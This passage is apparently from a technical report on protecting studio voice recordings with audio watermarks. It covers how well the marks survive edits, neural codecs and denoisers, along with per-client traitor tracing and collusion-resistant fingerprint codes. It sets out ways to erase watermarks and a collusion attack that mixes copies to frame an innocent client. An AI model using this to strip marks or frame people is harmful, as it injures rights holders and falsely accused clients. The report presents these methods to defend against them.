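SilentCipher's results after MP3 compression also differ, with 14% of messages recovered in RAW-Bench and 100% in the test by Kazempourradi and colleagues. Alignment may well explain the difference. MP3 encoding can add a short delay at the start of a file, and SilentCipher handles such shifts poorly. Kazempourradi and colleagues aligned each compressed file with the original before reading the watermark. They also used SilentCipher's 44.1 kHz model, while RAW-Bench used the 16 kHz one. Alignment does not explain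 the WavMark conflict, because they repeated the WavMark test without aligning the files and again recovered every message.

### One narration through five steps

Suppose the contractor marks the ten-minute narration with AudioSeal. The client trims the opening, raises the volume and exports an MP3. A producer adds the MP3 to a video and uploads it to a video platform. Finally, someone plays the video through a loudspeaker and records it on a phone.

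Chernin and Fetaya found that AudioSeal's ability to recognise a trimmed clip depends heavily on which end the client trims, even though it writes its code throughout the file. They counted a clip as recognised if enough bits of the code were correct. After they removed the first 20% of each clip, AudioSeal's score fell to 0.34, equivalent to recognising about a fifth of the marked clips. When they removed 95% from the end, it recognised practically all of them. RAW-Bench's result is consistent with this, as only 6% of messages were intact after a shift of up to a tenth of a second.

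The cause may be that AudioSeal processes audio in blocks of 320 samples, and a cut at the start changes where every later block begins. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that AudioSeal read its code well after compression, even without realignment, but audio software often removes the delay a codec adds, so their files may have been shifted very little.

Unlike most people who check watermarks, a contractor still has the original recording. It can slide the suspect copy along the original until the two match best, then fill the missing opening with silence. That should put the blocks back in their original positions.

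The volume change is a smaller threat. In RAW-Bench, AudioSeal kept 91% of its messages after a volume change, compared with 96% in unaltered files. Chernin and Fetaya saw no loss of detection when they reduced the amplitude to a fifth of its original level. Programs that raise loudness often also use a limiter, which holds down the peaks. AudioSeal kept 88% of its messages after limiting and 92% after the MP3 export.

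Uploading to a platform is the least understood step. Platforms convert videos into their own formats. They do not document how, according to *Efficient video integrity analysis through container characterization* (2021), a study of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Weibo. None of the benchmarks described here sent a marked file through a real platform. The closest evidence is on repeated compression, from *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026), a paper on watermarking generated speech. AudioSeal's detector still recognised every marked file after eight passes through MP3 or AAC at 64 kilobits per second, but only 76% after eight passes through Opus at 24 kilobits per second. These figures measure whether the mark was detected, not whether its code could be read.

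*DeAR* (2022), a paper on watermarks designed to survive re-recording, models it as room reverberation, then a filter that removes the lowest and highest frequencies, then noise. RAW-Bench tested such effects separately. AudioSeal kept at least 93% of its messages after noise, but 57% after the loss of low frequencies and 22% after reverberation. A small loudspeaker reproduces little bass, so re-recording from one is especially likely to damage a watermark held in the low frequencies.

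Multiplying the scores for volume (91%), MP3 (92%), an AAC conversion by the platform (96%) and reverberation (22%) gives about 18%, even if the contractor has repaired the trimming perfectly. Each score already includes the 4% of files that AudioSeal misreads without any edit, so the product counts those failures four times. Counting them once raises the result to about 20%.

The more serious problem is that the steps are not independent. If the files that fail after MP3 are mostly ones that reverberation would have ruined anyway, the true figure could be close to 22%. It could also be far lower, because MP3 may leave every bit readable by only a narrow margin, and mild reverberation may then be enough to change several of them. A full-message score would not reveal this, since it records whether the detector read the code but not how close it came to failing. O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues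 (2025) similarly note in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* that in practice these edits may come in cascades, which make detection harder than any single edit would.

The order of edits also matters. Adding reverberation before compression gives the encoder a denser sound to simplify, while adding it afterwards smears a watermark that compression has already weakened.

A contractor can measure the whole chain directly by watermarking 60 excerpts from different recordings, editing them as its clients usually do, uploading them to a private video page, and re-recording the result in an ordinary room. If the detector reads all 60 codes correctly, the contractor can be 95% confident that the failure rate for similar files put through the same chain is below about 5%.

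## Neural codecs and noise removers: processing that can erase watermarks

Neural codecs were among the most destructive edits in RAW-Bench. An MP3 export or a volume change leaves an altered version of the marked waveform, but neural codecs and some programs that remove background noise generate a new waveform. This new waveform can sound like the same recording but contain no usable trace of the watermark.

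### How a neural codec rebuilds speech

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *LATENT-MARK*, describe a neural codec as three operations, one after another:

output = D(Q(E(s)))

Here s is the recording. The encoder, E, turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers that describes it. The quantiser, Q, replaces each list with the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed table of such lists. The compressed file stores only each entry's position in the table. The decoder, D, is a neural network that generates a new waveform from the entries.

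Most neural codecs use several codebooks in turn. The first gives a rough match, and each later one adds a finer correction. In one version of the Descript Audio Codec (DAC), which Juvela used, the encoder produces 75 lists per second, and the codec has 32 codebooks of 1,024 entries each. Identifying one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so the codec stores 75 × 32 × 10 = 24,000 bits per second, a sixteenth of the data in uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sample rate. At a lower bitrate, the codec uses fewer codebooks and leaves out the finest corrections.

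Suppose a codebook held single numbers, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the encoder represented one moment of a narration as 0.43. A faint watermark might change that to 0.44. Both values round to 0.4, so the decoder generates the same sound whether or not the contractor marked the file. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a quantiser into their own watermarking system in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*. Bit accuracy stayed below about 70%, partly, they believe, because the rounding removed the mark.

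Most watermarks are exposed to this because their designers often rely on models of hearing similar to those behind codecs, as Juvela and Wang (2024) point out in *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis*. An MP3 encoder stores a coarse version of the original wave, in which part of the mark may remain, whereas a neural decoder fills in missing detail with plausible detail it generates. When Chen and colleagues passed a clip marked with AudioSeal through SNAC, a neural codec with a very low bitrate, the waveform's peaks changed in height and position.

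Whether a watermark survives a neural codec depends heavily on the bitrate. *CochlearMark* (2026), a paper on a watermark based on a model of the auditory nerve, reports that the mark was detectable in 87% of clips after compression with Meta's EnCodec codec at 24 kilobits per second, but in only 20% at 6 kilobits per second.

### Where a narration meets this software

Chernin and Fetaya say that voice calls, video conferences and online platforms routinely process speech with codecs, denoisers (programs that remove background noise) and other enhancement software. They do not say how many of those codecs are neural. In 2025, *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* raised the possibility that media platforms might use low-bitrate neural codecs and accidentally remove watermarks. For a contractor, denoisers are probably the more immediate concern, because an editor may well clean up a voice track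 before using it.

A firm that trains a speech generator may also store its recordings as codebook entries, because many generators work on these instead of sound. If the firm later turns the entries back into audio and passes that on, the recipient gets a regenerated copy.

Neural codecs and noise removers can erase a watermark even when the person using them doesn't intend to. Someone who does want to remove a watermark can use the same kinds of software, and doesn't need to know which watermark the file carries.

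### Five watermarks after codecs, denoisers and changes of speed

In April 2025, O'Reilly and colleagues published a test of five watermarks on 200 five-second clips of professionally recorded speech. They tested AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre Watermarking, MaskMark and the Collaborative watermark of Juvela and Wang. MaskMark strengthens or weakens parts of the spectrogram. The Collaborative watermark is a zero-bit mark that a neural network adds while regenerating the speech from a spectrogram.

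The table shows the share of marked clips that each detector recognised at 1% false positives. Bitrates are in kilobits per second (kbps).

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre Watermarking | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Opus | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 100% | 0% | 68% | 15% | 26% |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 100% | 0% | 92% | 22% | 69% |
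| FACodec, 4.8 kbps | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 44% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% | 37% |
| TiCodec, 3 kbps | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 41% |
| EnCodec variant for speech, 2.2 kbps | 1% | 0% | 6% | 7% | 2% |
| Denoiser, mild noise | 4% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Speed change, up to 5% | 15% | 0% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Pitch shift, up to one semitone | 4% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 71% |

The Collaborative watermark remained detectable in 37% to 44% of clips after three of the four speech codecs in the table, so O'Reilly and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that low-bitrate neural codecs reduce detection to near zero for every watermark. This watermark may still be unattractive for studio work, because the contractor would have to deliver regenerated speech.

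Bitrate alone does not predict whether a watermark survives a codec. AudioSeal's detector recognised every clip after the ESC codec at 9 kbps, but only 1% after Spectral Codec at 6.9 kbps. Timbre Watermarking and MaskMark still scored 56% and 64% after the same Spectral Codec processing.

If the detector is set to flag 1% of unmarked clips, a detection rate of 1% means it cannot distinguish marked clips from unmarked ones. A longer recording would not help. A ten-minute narration contains 120 five-second excerpts, and the detector would flag about one of them whether or not the contractor had marked the file. At a detection rate of 41%, it would flag about 49, and the contractor could be fairly confident that the mark was there. In practice, the difference would be less clear because excerpts from the same recording tend to be detected or missed together.

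O'Reilly and colleagues also made detection somewhat easier by setting a separate threshold for each kind of processing, using unmarked clips processed the same way. A contractor who finds a file online usually doesn't know how it was processed and can't adjust the threshold in this way.

Listening to the file would not reveal the loss. After every neural codec, an automatic transcript of the speech differed from the earlier one by about 1% of characters or less. A program that predicts listeners' ratings gave the processed speech between 4.59 and 4.81 out of 5, compared with 4.54 after MP3. Because the words and the voice remain, the contractor should be able to match the copy to the original recording, but would have no code to show which client's copy it came from.

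O'Reilly and colleagues tested a denoiser on clips with three levels of background noise. At the mildest level, where the speech had 100 times the power of the noise, the detectors for AudioSeal, Timbre Watermarking and MaskMark recognised every noisy clip. After denoising, they recognised at most 4%. The denoiser was generative, meaning it produces new speech based on the noisy recording, so it resembles the last step of a neural codec. The test does not show what the same program would do to a clean studio recording.

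Speed and pitch changes defeat some watermarks by moving the mark away from the times and frequencies where the detector looks. Speeding up a recording, for example, shortens it and raises every frequency. MaskMark's detector still worked perfectly after this change, while WavMark's detected nothing. The mark is still in the file, though, so a contractor with the original recording can measure how much faster the copy runs, slow it down by the same amount and run the detector again. A mark erased by a neural codec can't be recovered like this, because the information has gone.

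### When the detector finds the mark but can't read the code

In the table, AudioSeal does well after EnCodec and DAC, probably because its training included EnCodec. These figures measure only whether the detector found a mark. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, also checked whether AudioSeal's 16-bit code was readable in 2,000 three-second speech clips.

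After one pass through EnCodec at 24 kbps, AudioSeal's detector recognised every marked clip but read the complete code in only 65%. At 12 kbps, it recognised 98% and read the complete code in 20%. At 6 kbps, it recognised 61% and read the complete code in only 0.1%. Repeated passes had a similar effect. After two passes at 24 kbps, the detector recognised 88% of clips and read 20% of the codes, and after four it recognised 11% and read almost none.

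Even detection becomes less certain at very low bitrates, because the codec also makes unmarked speech look marked. At 1.5 kbps, the detector flagged 7.6% of unmarked clips, compared with 0.5% at 24 kbps.

### Training a watermark on newer codecs

In November 2026, Juvela and colleagues at Aalto University and Japan's National Institute of Informatics published a test that used several newer codecs on 1,000 recordings of up to ten seconds each. Three of them, Mimi, SNAC and NanoCodec, store speech at 1 to 2 kbps, so each second takes up roughly as much data as two or three lines of text.

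The study also introduced a watermark that uses DAC. DAC's encoder and quantiser stay unchanged, and its decoder learns to generate speech that carries a mark. During training, the marked speech passes through another codec before it reaches the detector, so the decoder learns to make marks that survive that codec.

Juvela trained several versions that differed only in the codec used at this stage, and detection depended heavily on that choice. The watermark from the version trained with EnCodec was detectable in 99.7% of recordings after EnCodec, but in about 1% after Mimi or SNAC, and in only 21% of recordings that had not been through a codec. Training with Mimi gave 97% after Mimi and 2% after SNAC. The version trained with both did best overall, and the table compares it with AudioSeal and WavMark, again at 1% false positives.

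| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| EnCodec, 12 kbps | 99.2% | 2.5% | 97.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 2.2% | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| NanoCodec, 1.9 kbps | 0.9% | 0.4% | 77.2% |
| Mimi, 1.1 kbps | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.6% |
| SNAC, 1 kbps | 1.0% | 1.1% | 80.0% |
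| Two random neural codecs | 7.2% | 1.1% | 50.9% |
| Three random neural codecs | 1.8% | 0.1% | 21.9% |
| Room reverberation | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |

The results for NanoCodec and SpeechTokenizer are the most encouraging, because the new system was not trained on either codec. Juvela suggests that Mimi and SNAC keep so little of the signal, while still sounding good, that the watermark has to be carried in parts of the speech that any codec must preserve.

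The system has serious drawbacks for a contractor. It is zero-bit, so it cannot identify a client. It performs much worse than the older systems after reverberation, and Juvela did not test it against denoisers. It also works at a 24 kHz sample rate, so the marked speech contains nothing above 12 kHz. Within that range the quality appears good, as 26 listeners gave the marked speech ratings that did not differ measurably from those for the original recordings.

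WavMark's result after DAC contradicts the earlier study, in which WavMark's detector recognised no clips, probably because the two studies used different versions of DAC. Juvela used the 24 kHz version, while O'Reilly and colleagues appear to have used the 44.1 kHz version. Brulec and colleagues also detected WavMark in no clips after a 44.1 kHz version. In *NeuMark*, Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) read 91% of WavMark's bits correctly after the 24 kHz version, but only 50%, no better than guessing, after the 16 kHz version. A claim that a watermark "survives DAC" is therefore hard to interpret without the version and bitrate.

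### CRAW: robustness paid for in sound quality

Chernin and Fetaya's CRAW, presented in September 2026, comes closer to what a contractor needs. It is a post-hoc watermark with a 10-bit payload and builds on Timbre Watermarking, which had almost no resistance to neural codecs.

They first retrained the system with a wider range of damage, including one neural codec, FACodec, and a simple simulated denoiser. On TiCodec, which was not part of the training, the detection score rose from 0.03 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But sound quality fell sharply. The watermarked speech's score dropped from 4.02 to 3.06 on PESQ, a computed measure on which an unchanged recording scores about 4.6.

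Three further changes recovered most of the loss:

| Version | PESQ | Detection score after TiCodec |
|---|---|---|
| Timbre Watermarking | 4.02 | 0.03 |
| With wider training | 3.06 | 0.90 |
| With selective reading | 3.58 | 0.95 |
| With masking | 4.09 | 0.68 |
| With repetition (complete CRAW) | 4.01 | 0.84 |

In selective reading, the detector gives some moments more weight than others, so the mark no longer has to be equally strong throughout. In masking, the software finds the 10% of the spectrogram that affects PESQ most and restores the original sound there. This improves the score but removes part of the watermark, so the system writes each of the 10 bits three times. Repetition worked better than more elaborate error-correcting codes because neural codecs spread their errors fairly evenly over the message.

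On the full test set of 2,620 clips, CRAW scored 0.97 after FACodec, 0.99 after EnCodec at 6 kbps and 0.83 after TiCodec. At a 1% false alarm rate, these scores correspond to recognising about 96%, 98% and 71% of marked clips. None of the five rival systems scored above 0.25 on any of the three codecs. After two denoisers, at two noise levels, CRAW scored between 0.94 and 0.99. One rival, AWARE, scored between 0.61 and 0.86 on the same test, so denoisers do not erase every existing watermark.

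CRAW's quality figures deserve some caution because its masking step optimises PESQ, which is also Chernin and Fetaya's main evidence of quality. They relied on computed measures instead of a panel of listeners. Judging by signal-to-noise ratio, CRAW's change to the speech has about nine times the power of Timbre Watermarking's. A contractor should listen to marked studio recordings before adopting CRAW.

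The payload is also short. Chernin and Fetaya report whether enough bits matched the expected code, which is easier than reading an unknown code in full. If unmarked speech produces random bits, a 1% false-alarm rate means requiring about nine of ten bits to be correct, so a clip can count as recognised even if one bit of its code is wrong. Ten bits allow only 1,024 codes. If a contractor has given codes to 200 clients, a random reading has about a 20% chance of matching one of them exactly, compared with 0.3% for a 16-bit code.

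### Putting the mark in the codec's own description

Several recent systems try to place the watermark directly in a codec's latent representation, the numbers it uses to describe speech.

Latent-Mark, the system of Chen and colleagues, starts from the encoder's output, a list of numbers z for each moment of the recording. The user picks a secret direction v, itself a list of numbers of the same length. The detector calculates how far the description leans in that direction on average over all L moments:

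score = (z₁·v + z₂·v + … + z_L·v) / L

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. To mark a recording, the software adjusts the waveform in 150 small steps until the score is clearly higher than unmarked speech normally produces, while limiting how much any sample can change. Each moment of the recording needs only a slight change, because all the changes raise the score and their effects add up.

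On two collections of speech, Latent-Mark's watermark survived SNAC in 93% and 81% of clips, compared with 8% and 5% for AudioSeal. The test favoured Latent-Mark, which had used SNAC's own encoder to create the marks. A version built on several codecs survived in 77% and 74% of clips, but its detector also flagged 20% and 10% of unmarked clips, far too many for searching the internet. Latent-Mark is also zero-bit. A contractor could in principle choose a different direction for each client, but checking a file against 200 directions would multiply the false alarms.

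NeuMark, by Wu and colleagues, spreads a 16-bit code over all eight codebook levels of SpeechTokenizer, a codec whose decoder then generates the marked speech. In the more robust of its two versions, the detector recovered 98% of the bits correctly after EnCodec at 6 kbps and practically all of them after DAC. At 98% bit accuracy, about 72% of codes would have all 16 bits correct if errors were independent. After WavTokenizer, which describes speech with a single codebook, the detector recovered 54% of the bits, barely better than guessing.

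However, NeuMark lowers the quality of the recording. Compared with the original speech, its two versions scored 2.3 and 2.5 on PESQ, while AudioSeal scored 4.4. Most of the loss comes from the SpeechTokenizer codec, not the watermark. Compared with unmarked speech that had gone through the same codec, the better-sounding version scored 4.4. But a client who has paid for a studio narration will expect the marked recording to match studio quality.

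Brulec and colleagues built a simpler system, DeltaMark, in which each 16-bit code always makes the same change to EnCodec's description, whatever the speaker says. After EnCodec at 6 kbps, their detector found the watermark in 93% of clips and read the complete code in 37%, while AudioSeal's code was almost never readable. After DAC, DeltaMark's detector read the complete code in 57% to 76% of clips, but after TiCodec it found the watermark in only 7% and read no codes. The sound quality, 3.3 on PESQ, is again below that of conventional watermarks.

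Hu and colleagues found the same trade-off with a 32-bit code. As they put more weight on EnCodec in training, bit accuracy after EnCodec compression rose from 79% to 97%, while the PESQ quality score fell from 3.73 to 3.43. Converting the audio to 16 kHz before EnCodec still reduced bit accuracy almost to chance.

CRAW, which works on the ordinary spectrogram, did far better against TiCodec than DeltaMark did. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different clips and measures, but it suggests that a watermark doesn't have to be embedded in a codec's latent representation to survive. Training against a suitable codec may work as well as latent embedding for pushing the mark into features that other codecs keep.

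### Would an ideal codec remove every inaudible mark?

Thielemann (2019) raised the argument that all these efforts must eventually fail in *Watermarking vs. Lossy compression*, a post to the mailing list of FFmpeg, a program for converting audio and video. If a watermark is imperceptible but survives compression, he asked, doesn't that mean the compression could have been better?

An ideal codec, as defined here, gives the same output for any two recordings that a listener cannot tell apart. If a listener cannot tell the marked narration from the unmarked one, as we assume, the codec gives the same output for both, and no detector can work out from that output which one went in.

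However, no useful codec can meet this definition. Suppose someone makes many copies of a narration, each louder than the last by too little to hear. An ideal codec would have to give the same output for each neighbouring pair, and therefore for every copy, even though anyone can hear the difference between the quietest and the loudest. Any codec that keeps this difference must give different outputs for some recordings that sound identical.

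In the codebook example, 0.49 and 0.51 might sound the same, but they round to 0.4 and 0.6. A watermark can shift many values slightly in one direction, so that more of them cross a boundary than would by chance. The regenerated speech then contains a pattern that a detector can find.

An experiment by Brulec and colleagues supports this reply. They changed EnCodec's representation of some speech, generated audio from it, ran that audio through the codec at 24 kbps and measured how much of the change remained. About 46% of DeltaMark's changes remained, compared with 24% of random changes of the same size. At 6 kbps, the figures were 38% and 16%. EnCodec therefore preserves changes in some directions much better than in others, and a watermark can be trained to use those directions.

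Another approach is to allow the watermark to be slightly audible. *Robust Spatial-spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking* (2020) argues that because compression removes most of what people cannot see in a picture, a mark that survives has to slightly alter what they can see. In speech, this could mean making a pause a little longer or a vowel a little higher in pitch. Listeners who compared the two versions closely might hear a difference, but someone who heard only the marked version would have no reason to suspect one. O'Reilly and colleagues call existing post-hoc watermarks shallow because they cannot alter pitch, pronunciation or timing. For a human narrator, though, such changes affect the performance, and the narrator or the client may refuse them.

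As codecs improve, they may leave less room for watermarks. Wu and colleagues think that WavTokenizer fails to preserve their watermark because its single codebook needs nearly all its capacity for the speech. Juvela expects watermarks trained against the newest codecs to survive older ones too, but the failures of AudioSeal and WavMark show that watermarks trained against older codecs don't necessarily survive newer ones. This is a particular problem for a contractor, who can replace the detector years after delivery but can't replace the watermark in files that clients already have.

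## Marking each client's copy differently to find the source of a leak

A contractor who sells the same recording to several clients can assign each client a code, run the watermark generator once per client to embed that code as the payload, and keep a private list of who received which code. If a copy leaks, the contractor can read its code with the detector and look up the client. Researchers call this traitor tracing or fingerprinting, though it is unrelated to acoustic fingerprints. It works only while the code is readable, and both ordinary editing and neural codecs can make the code unreadable.

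### The film screeners of 2004

Hollywood studios used this method in the 2003–04 awards season. They put an identifying mark on every screener (an advance copy on videocassette) they sent to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who vote on the Oscars. The Academy also made its members sign a pledge not to share the tapes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspected Movie Pirate Arrested*. In January 2004, Warner Bros. told the FBI that *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River* were available to download from the internet.

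The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) explains that the watermark in a leaked file identified the individual tape, which investigators could then link to its recipient. The investigation covered seven films, and according to the department, the marks in all seven pointed to the actor Carmine Caridi, an Academy member for about 22 years.

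Caridi told investigators that he had been sending his screeners to a friend in Illinois, Russell Sprague, for five years, and had thought Sprague was a film buff. Sprague said he made up to six copies of each tape for relatives and friends. He also gave copies to a third person in exchange for free use of a courier account. The watermark could not show which of these people put the films online, because every copy carried Caridi's mark.

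The U.S. Department of Justice (2004) announced that Sprague pleaded guilty in April 2004 to one count of criminal copyright infringement involving more than 200 screeners. According to TV Technology's *Academy boots actor involved in screener controversy*, the Academy's board voted unanimously to expel Caridi for breaking his signed agreement, and Columbia Pictures and Warner Bros. sued both men.

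The watermark was only the first step in the investigation. Caridi's cooperation led the FBI to Sprague, and a search of Sprague's house turned up hundreds of tapes. The pledge allowed the Academy to punish Caridi for sharing the tapes, regardless of who uploaded them. A contractor doesn't have the FBI's search powers, but it can include a similar pledge in its agreement to make the client responsible for its copy, however it leaks.

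### Marked albums and disputed accusations

Record labels have used watermarks in the same way on the advance CDs they send to music critics. In 2007, the label Ba Da Bing found a forthcoming album by the band Beirut on a file-sharing network, and the watermark identified the copy as the one sent to the critic Erik Davis. Davis writes in Techgnosis' *My Data Crime* (2007) that he had not noticed his name on the disc, which he could no longer find and suspected he had given to a thrift store by mistake. He also says the label's owner gave him less than a day to reply, while he was away in the desert, before emailing publicists and other labels about him.

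In 2011, the London label Ninja Tune traced two leaked albums to CDs it had posted to a journalist at the German magazine *Backspin*, and named him on its website. He denied that anyone on the staff had leaked them and said copies were online before his arrived. The label replied that the link he cited was a fake. It conceded that he might not be the culprit, since the discs had been lying on the magazine's listening pile, but said it held the staff collectively responsible, according to Exclaim!'s *Ninja Tune Publicly Wars with Journalist Accused of Leaking Albums Online* (2011). In 2015, investigators linked a leaked screener of *The Hateful Eight* to a film executive, who said he had never touched the disc. An assistant had signed for it, according to Engadget's *Leaked 'Hateful Eight' DVD screener linked to Hollywood exec* (2015).

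The accused people in these disputes disputed what happened to the disc after delivery, which a watermark can't record. None of them showed that the label or studio had misread the mark. A voice client is often a company with many employees and subcontractors, so the same dispute is likely. The contractor can narrow it by asking the client to name everyone who will receive the file and issuing a separate code for each person.

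Watermarks may do more to prevent leaks than to trace them. Peter Quicke of Ninja Tune told Fact in *Inside album leaks* (2015) that watermarks mostly work because leakers don't want to be caught, and that warning stickers do little. He added that a label still has to know its recipients reasonably well. This is one label's experience, and the 2011 albums leaked despite their watermarks. A watermark also can't deter a client who doesn't know about it, so a contractor who wants deterrence has to give up some secrecy.

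### How many clients sixteen bits can serve

If a contractor uses all 65,536 sixteen-bit codes, one misread bit can point to the wrong client. Error correction avoids this by using only some of the codes, chosen so that any two differ in several places. A reading with one or two wrong bits is still closer to the right code than to any other.

The table shows this trade-off for three standard codes (extended Hamming, Nordstrom–Robinson and Reed–Muller). The figures are for a detector that reads 95% of bits correctly, with independent errors. The last column gives the chance that sixteen random bits match one of 30 clients.

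| Wrong bits corrected | Codes available | Files traced correctly | Chance match with 30 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 44% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 2,048 | 81% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 256 | 96% | 6% |
| 3 | 32 | 99% | 32% |

The rise in chance matches is a bigger problem than having only 256 codes, which would be enough for many contractors. When the software corrects two errors, it accepts 137 different readings as the same client's code: the exact code, 16 readings with one wrong bit and 120 with two. It may then match a file whose code has become unreadable to an innocent client. AudioSeal's separate check for a watermark doesn't prevent this, because its detector often still finds the mark after a neural codec has scrambled the code.

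A longer payload would help with both problems. Li and colleagues tested their speech watermark, LambdaMark, with 16, 32 and 48 bits, and on unaltered speech it returned 99.88%, 99.75% and 98.67% of the bits correctly. If the errors are independent, only about 53% of the 48-bit codes would be read without error. But a standard error-correcting code that uses half of the 48 bits for correction can repair five wrong bits, which would recover practically all of them. The other 24 bits still allow 16.8 million different codes, and random bits would match one of 200 clients about once in 730,000 tries.

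### When clients combine their copies

Two clients who hold the same recording with different codes can defeat the method by working together, which researchers call collusion. If they line up their copies and subtract one from the other, the speech cancels out and only the difference between the two watermarks remains. They can also simply mix the copies. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes the result, which for two clients is

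mixed copy = x + (w₁ + w₂) / 2

where x is the original recording and w₁ and w₂ are the two watermarks. The speech keeps its full strength, while each watermark drops to half. Where the two codes have the same bit, both marks push the detector towards it, so the bit will probably survive. Where they differ, the marks pull in opposite directions and the reading could go either way.

Two random 16-bit codes differ in eight places on average. Suppose the detector's reading of the mixed copy matches the first client's code in four of those places and the second client's in the other four. The reading is then four bits away from each guilty client's code. If the contractor has 198 other clients with random codes, there is an 88% chance that at least one of those codes is closer to the reading, so accusing the client with the nearest code would usually mean accusing someone innocent.

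Colluders can also try to frame a particular client. The same 2026 paper describes an attack in which they mix their copies in unequal proportions, so that for each bit, the copies that match the victim's code outweigh the rest. They need to know their own codes and the victim's, but they don't need to run the detector on their attempts. They also need enough copies, because mixing can't change a bit that is the same in all of them. Issuing codes at random rather than in numerical order makes the victim's code harder to guess.

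A single buyer can carry out a collusion attack by ordering the same recording under two names and comparing the copies. A client could also use an unmarked excerpt from the contractor's website. Subtracting the excerpt from the marked copy isolates the watermark in that passage, and the client can also replace the marked passage with the excerpt. If the contractor makes a separate recording for each client, there is no second copy to compare.

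### Tardos's code

In 2003, the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that can identify at least one colluder even after several clients have combined their copies. Its length in bits, as Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, state it, is

m = 100 × c² × ⌈ln(1/e)⌉

Here c is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, e is the accepted chance of accusing any given innocent client, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For two colluders and e = 0.001, the natural logarithm is 6.9, which rounds up to 7, so the code needs 100 × 4 × 7 = 2,800 bits.

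To build the code, the contractor picks a secret probability p for each position, usually close to 0 or 1. It then gives each client a 1 in that position with probability p, and a 0 otherwise. When a leaked copy turns up, the contractor compares its bits with each client's code and gives each client a score. Sharing a rare bit with the leaked copy raises a client's score much more than sharing a common one.

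*Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) analyses a version in which clients gain points where their code matches the leaked copy and lose points where it differs. Suppose p, the probability that a client's code has a 1 at a given position, is 0.1. If the leaked copy has a 1 there, a client with a 1 gains 3 points and a client with a 0 loses a third of a point. If the leaked copy has a 0, a client with a 1 loses 3 points and a client with a 0 gains a third of a point. An innocent client's bits have no connection with the leaked copy, so its expected gain is zero (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ when the leaked copy has a 1). The leaked code consists of the colluders' own bits, so their combined score tends to grow with every position. The contractor accuses any client whose score passes a threshold.

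The proof assumes that colluders can change the code only where their copies differ (the marking assumption). Škorić and colleagues say Tardos proved his result for seven or more colluders, while Laarhoven and de Weger say he proved it for two or more. Laarhoven and de Weger's own proof, for a shorter code, does cover two.

AudioSeal's 16-bit payload is far too short for a 2,800-bit code, but a contractor could cut the recording into pieces and put a different 16 bits of the client's code in each. At the 5.33 bits per second that Özer and colleagues used for AudioSeal, this takes 175 pieces of three seconds each, or 8 minutes and 45 seconds of speech, so the ten-minute narration is just long enough. A thirty-second excerpt, however, would hold only 160 of the 2,800 bits, and the contractor would have to match it to the original to know which 160.

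A value of 0.001 for e applies to each innocent client separately, so with 198 innocent clients, the chance of accusing at least one could be as high as 18%. To keep that chance below 0.1% for 200 clients, e must be 0.000005. The code then needs 5,200 bits, more than the narration can hold.

### Shorter codes for small groups

Later work has shortened these codes. Laarhoven and de Weger replaced the factor of 100 with 23.79 and dropped the rounding inside the formula. For very large groups of colluders, their factor falls to about 4.93. According to *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014), the shortest possible code for n users and a large number of colluders, c, has a length of about 2c² ln n.

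Most contractors are more concerned with small groups of colluding clients. Nuida designed a code for up to three colluders in *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (2010). He points out that recipients would find it hard to form a large coalition in secret when the distributor knows who they are, as a company does when it circulates secret documents. The same is probably true of a contractor's clients.

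| Code | Colluders | Accepted error | Bits | Speech needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos | 2 | 0.1% per innocent client | 2,800 | 8 min 45 s |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 2 | 0.1% per innocent client | 658 | 2 min 3 s |
| Tardos | 2 | 0.1% across 200 clients | 5,200 | 16 min 16 s |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 2 | 0.1% across 200 clients | 1,162 | 3 min 38 s |
| Nuida | up to 3 | 0.9% for 100 clients, including failure to catch anyone | 135 | 25 s |

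Nuida's tracing software first looks for any client whose code matches the leaked one in suspiciously many places. If it finds none, it lists every group of three clients who could have produced the leaked code together, then looks for clients that these groups have in common. Three innocent clients could have supplied a given bit of the leaked code unless all three have the opposite bit, so the probability that they could is 7/8. The probability that they could have supplied all 135 bits is (7/8)¹³⁵, or about one in 70 million. With 97 innocent clients there are 147,440 such groups, so the chance that any of them fits is about 0.2%. Other kinds of error bring Nuida's total error probability to 0.9%.

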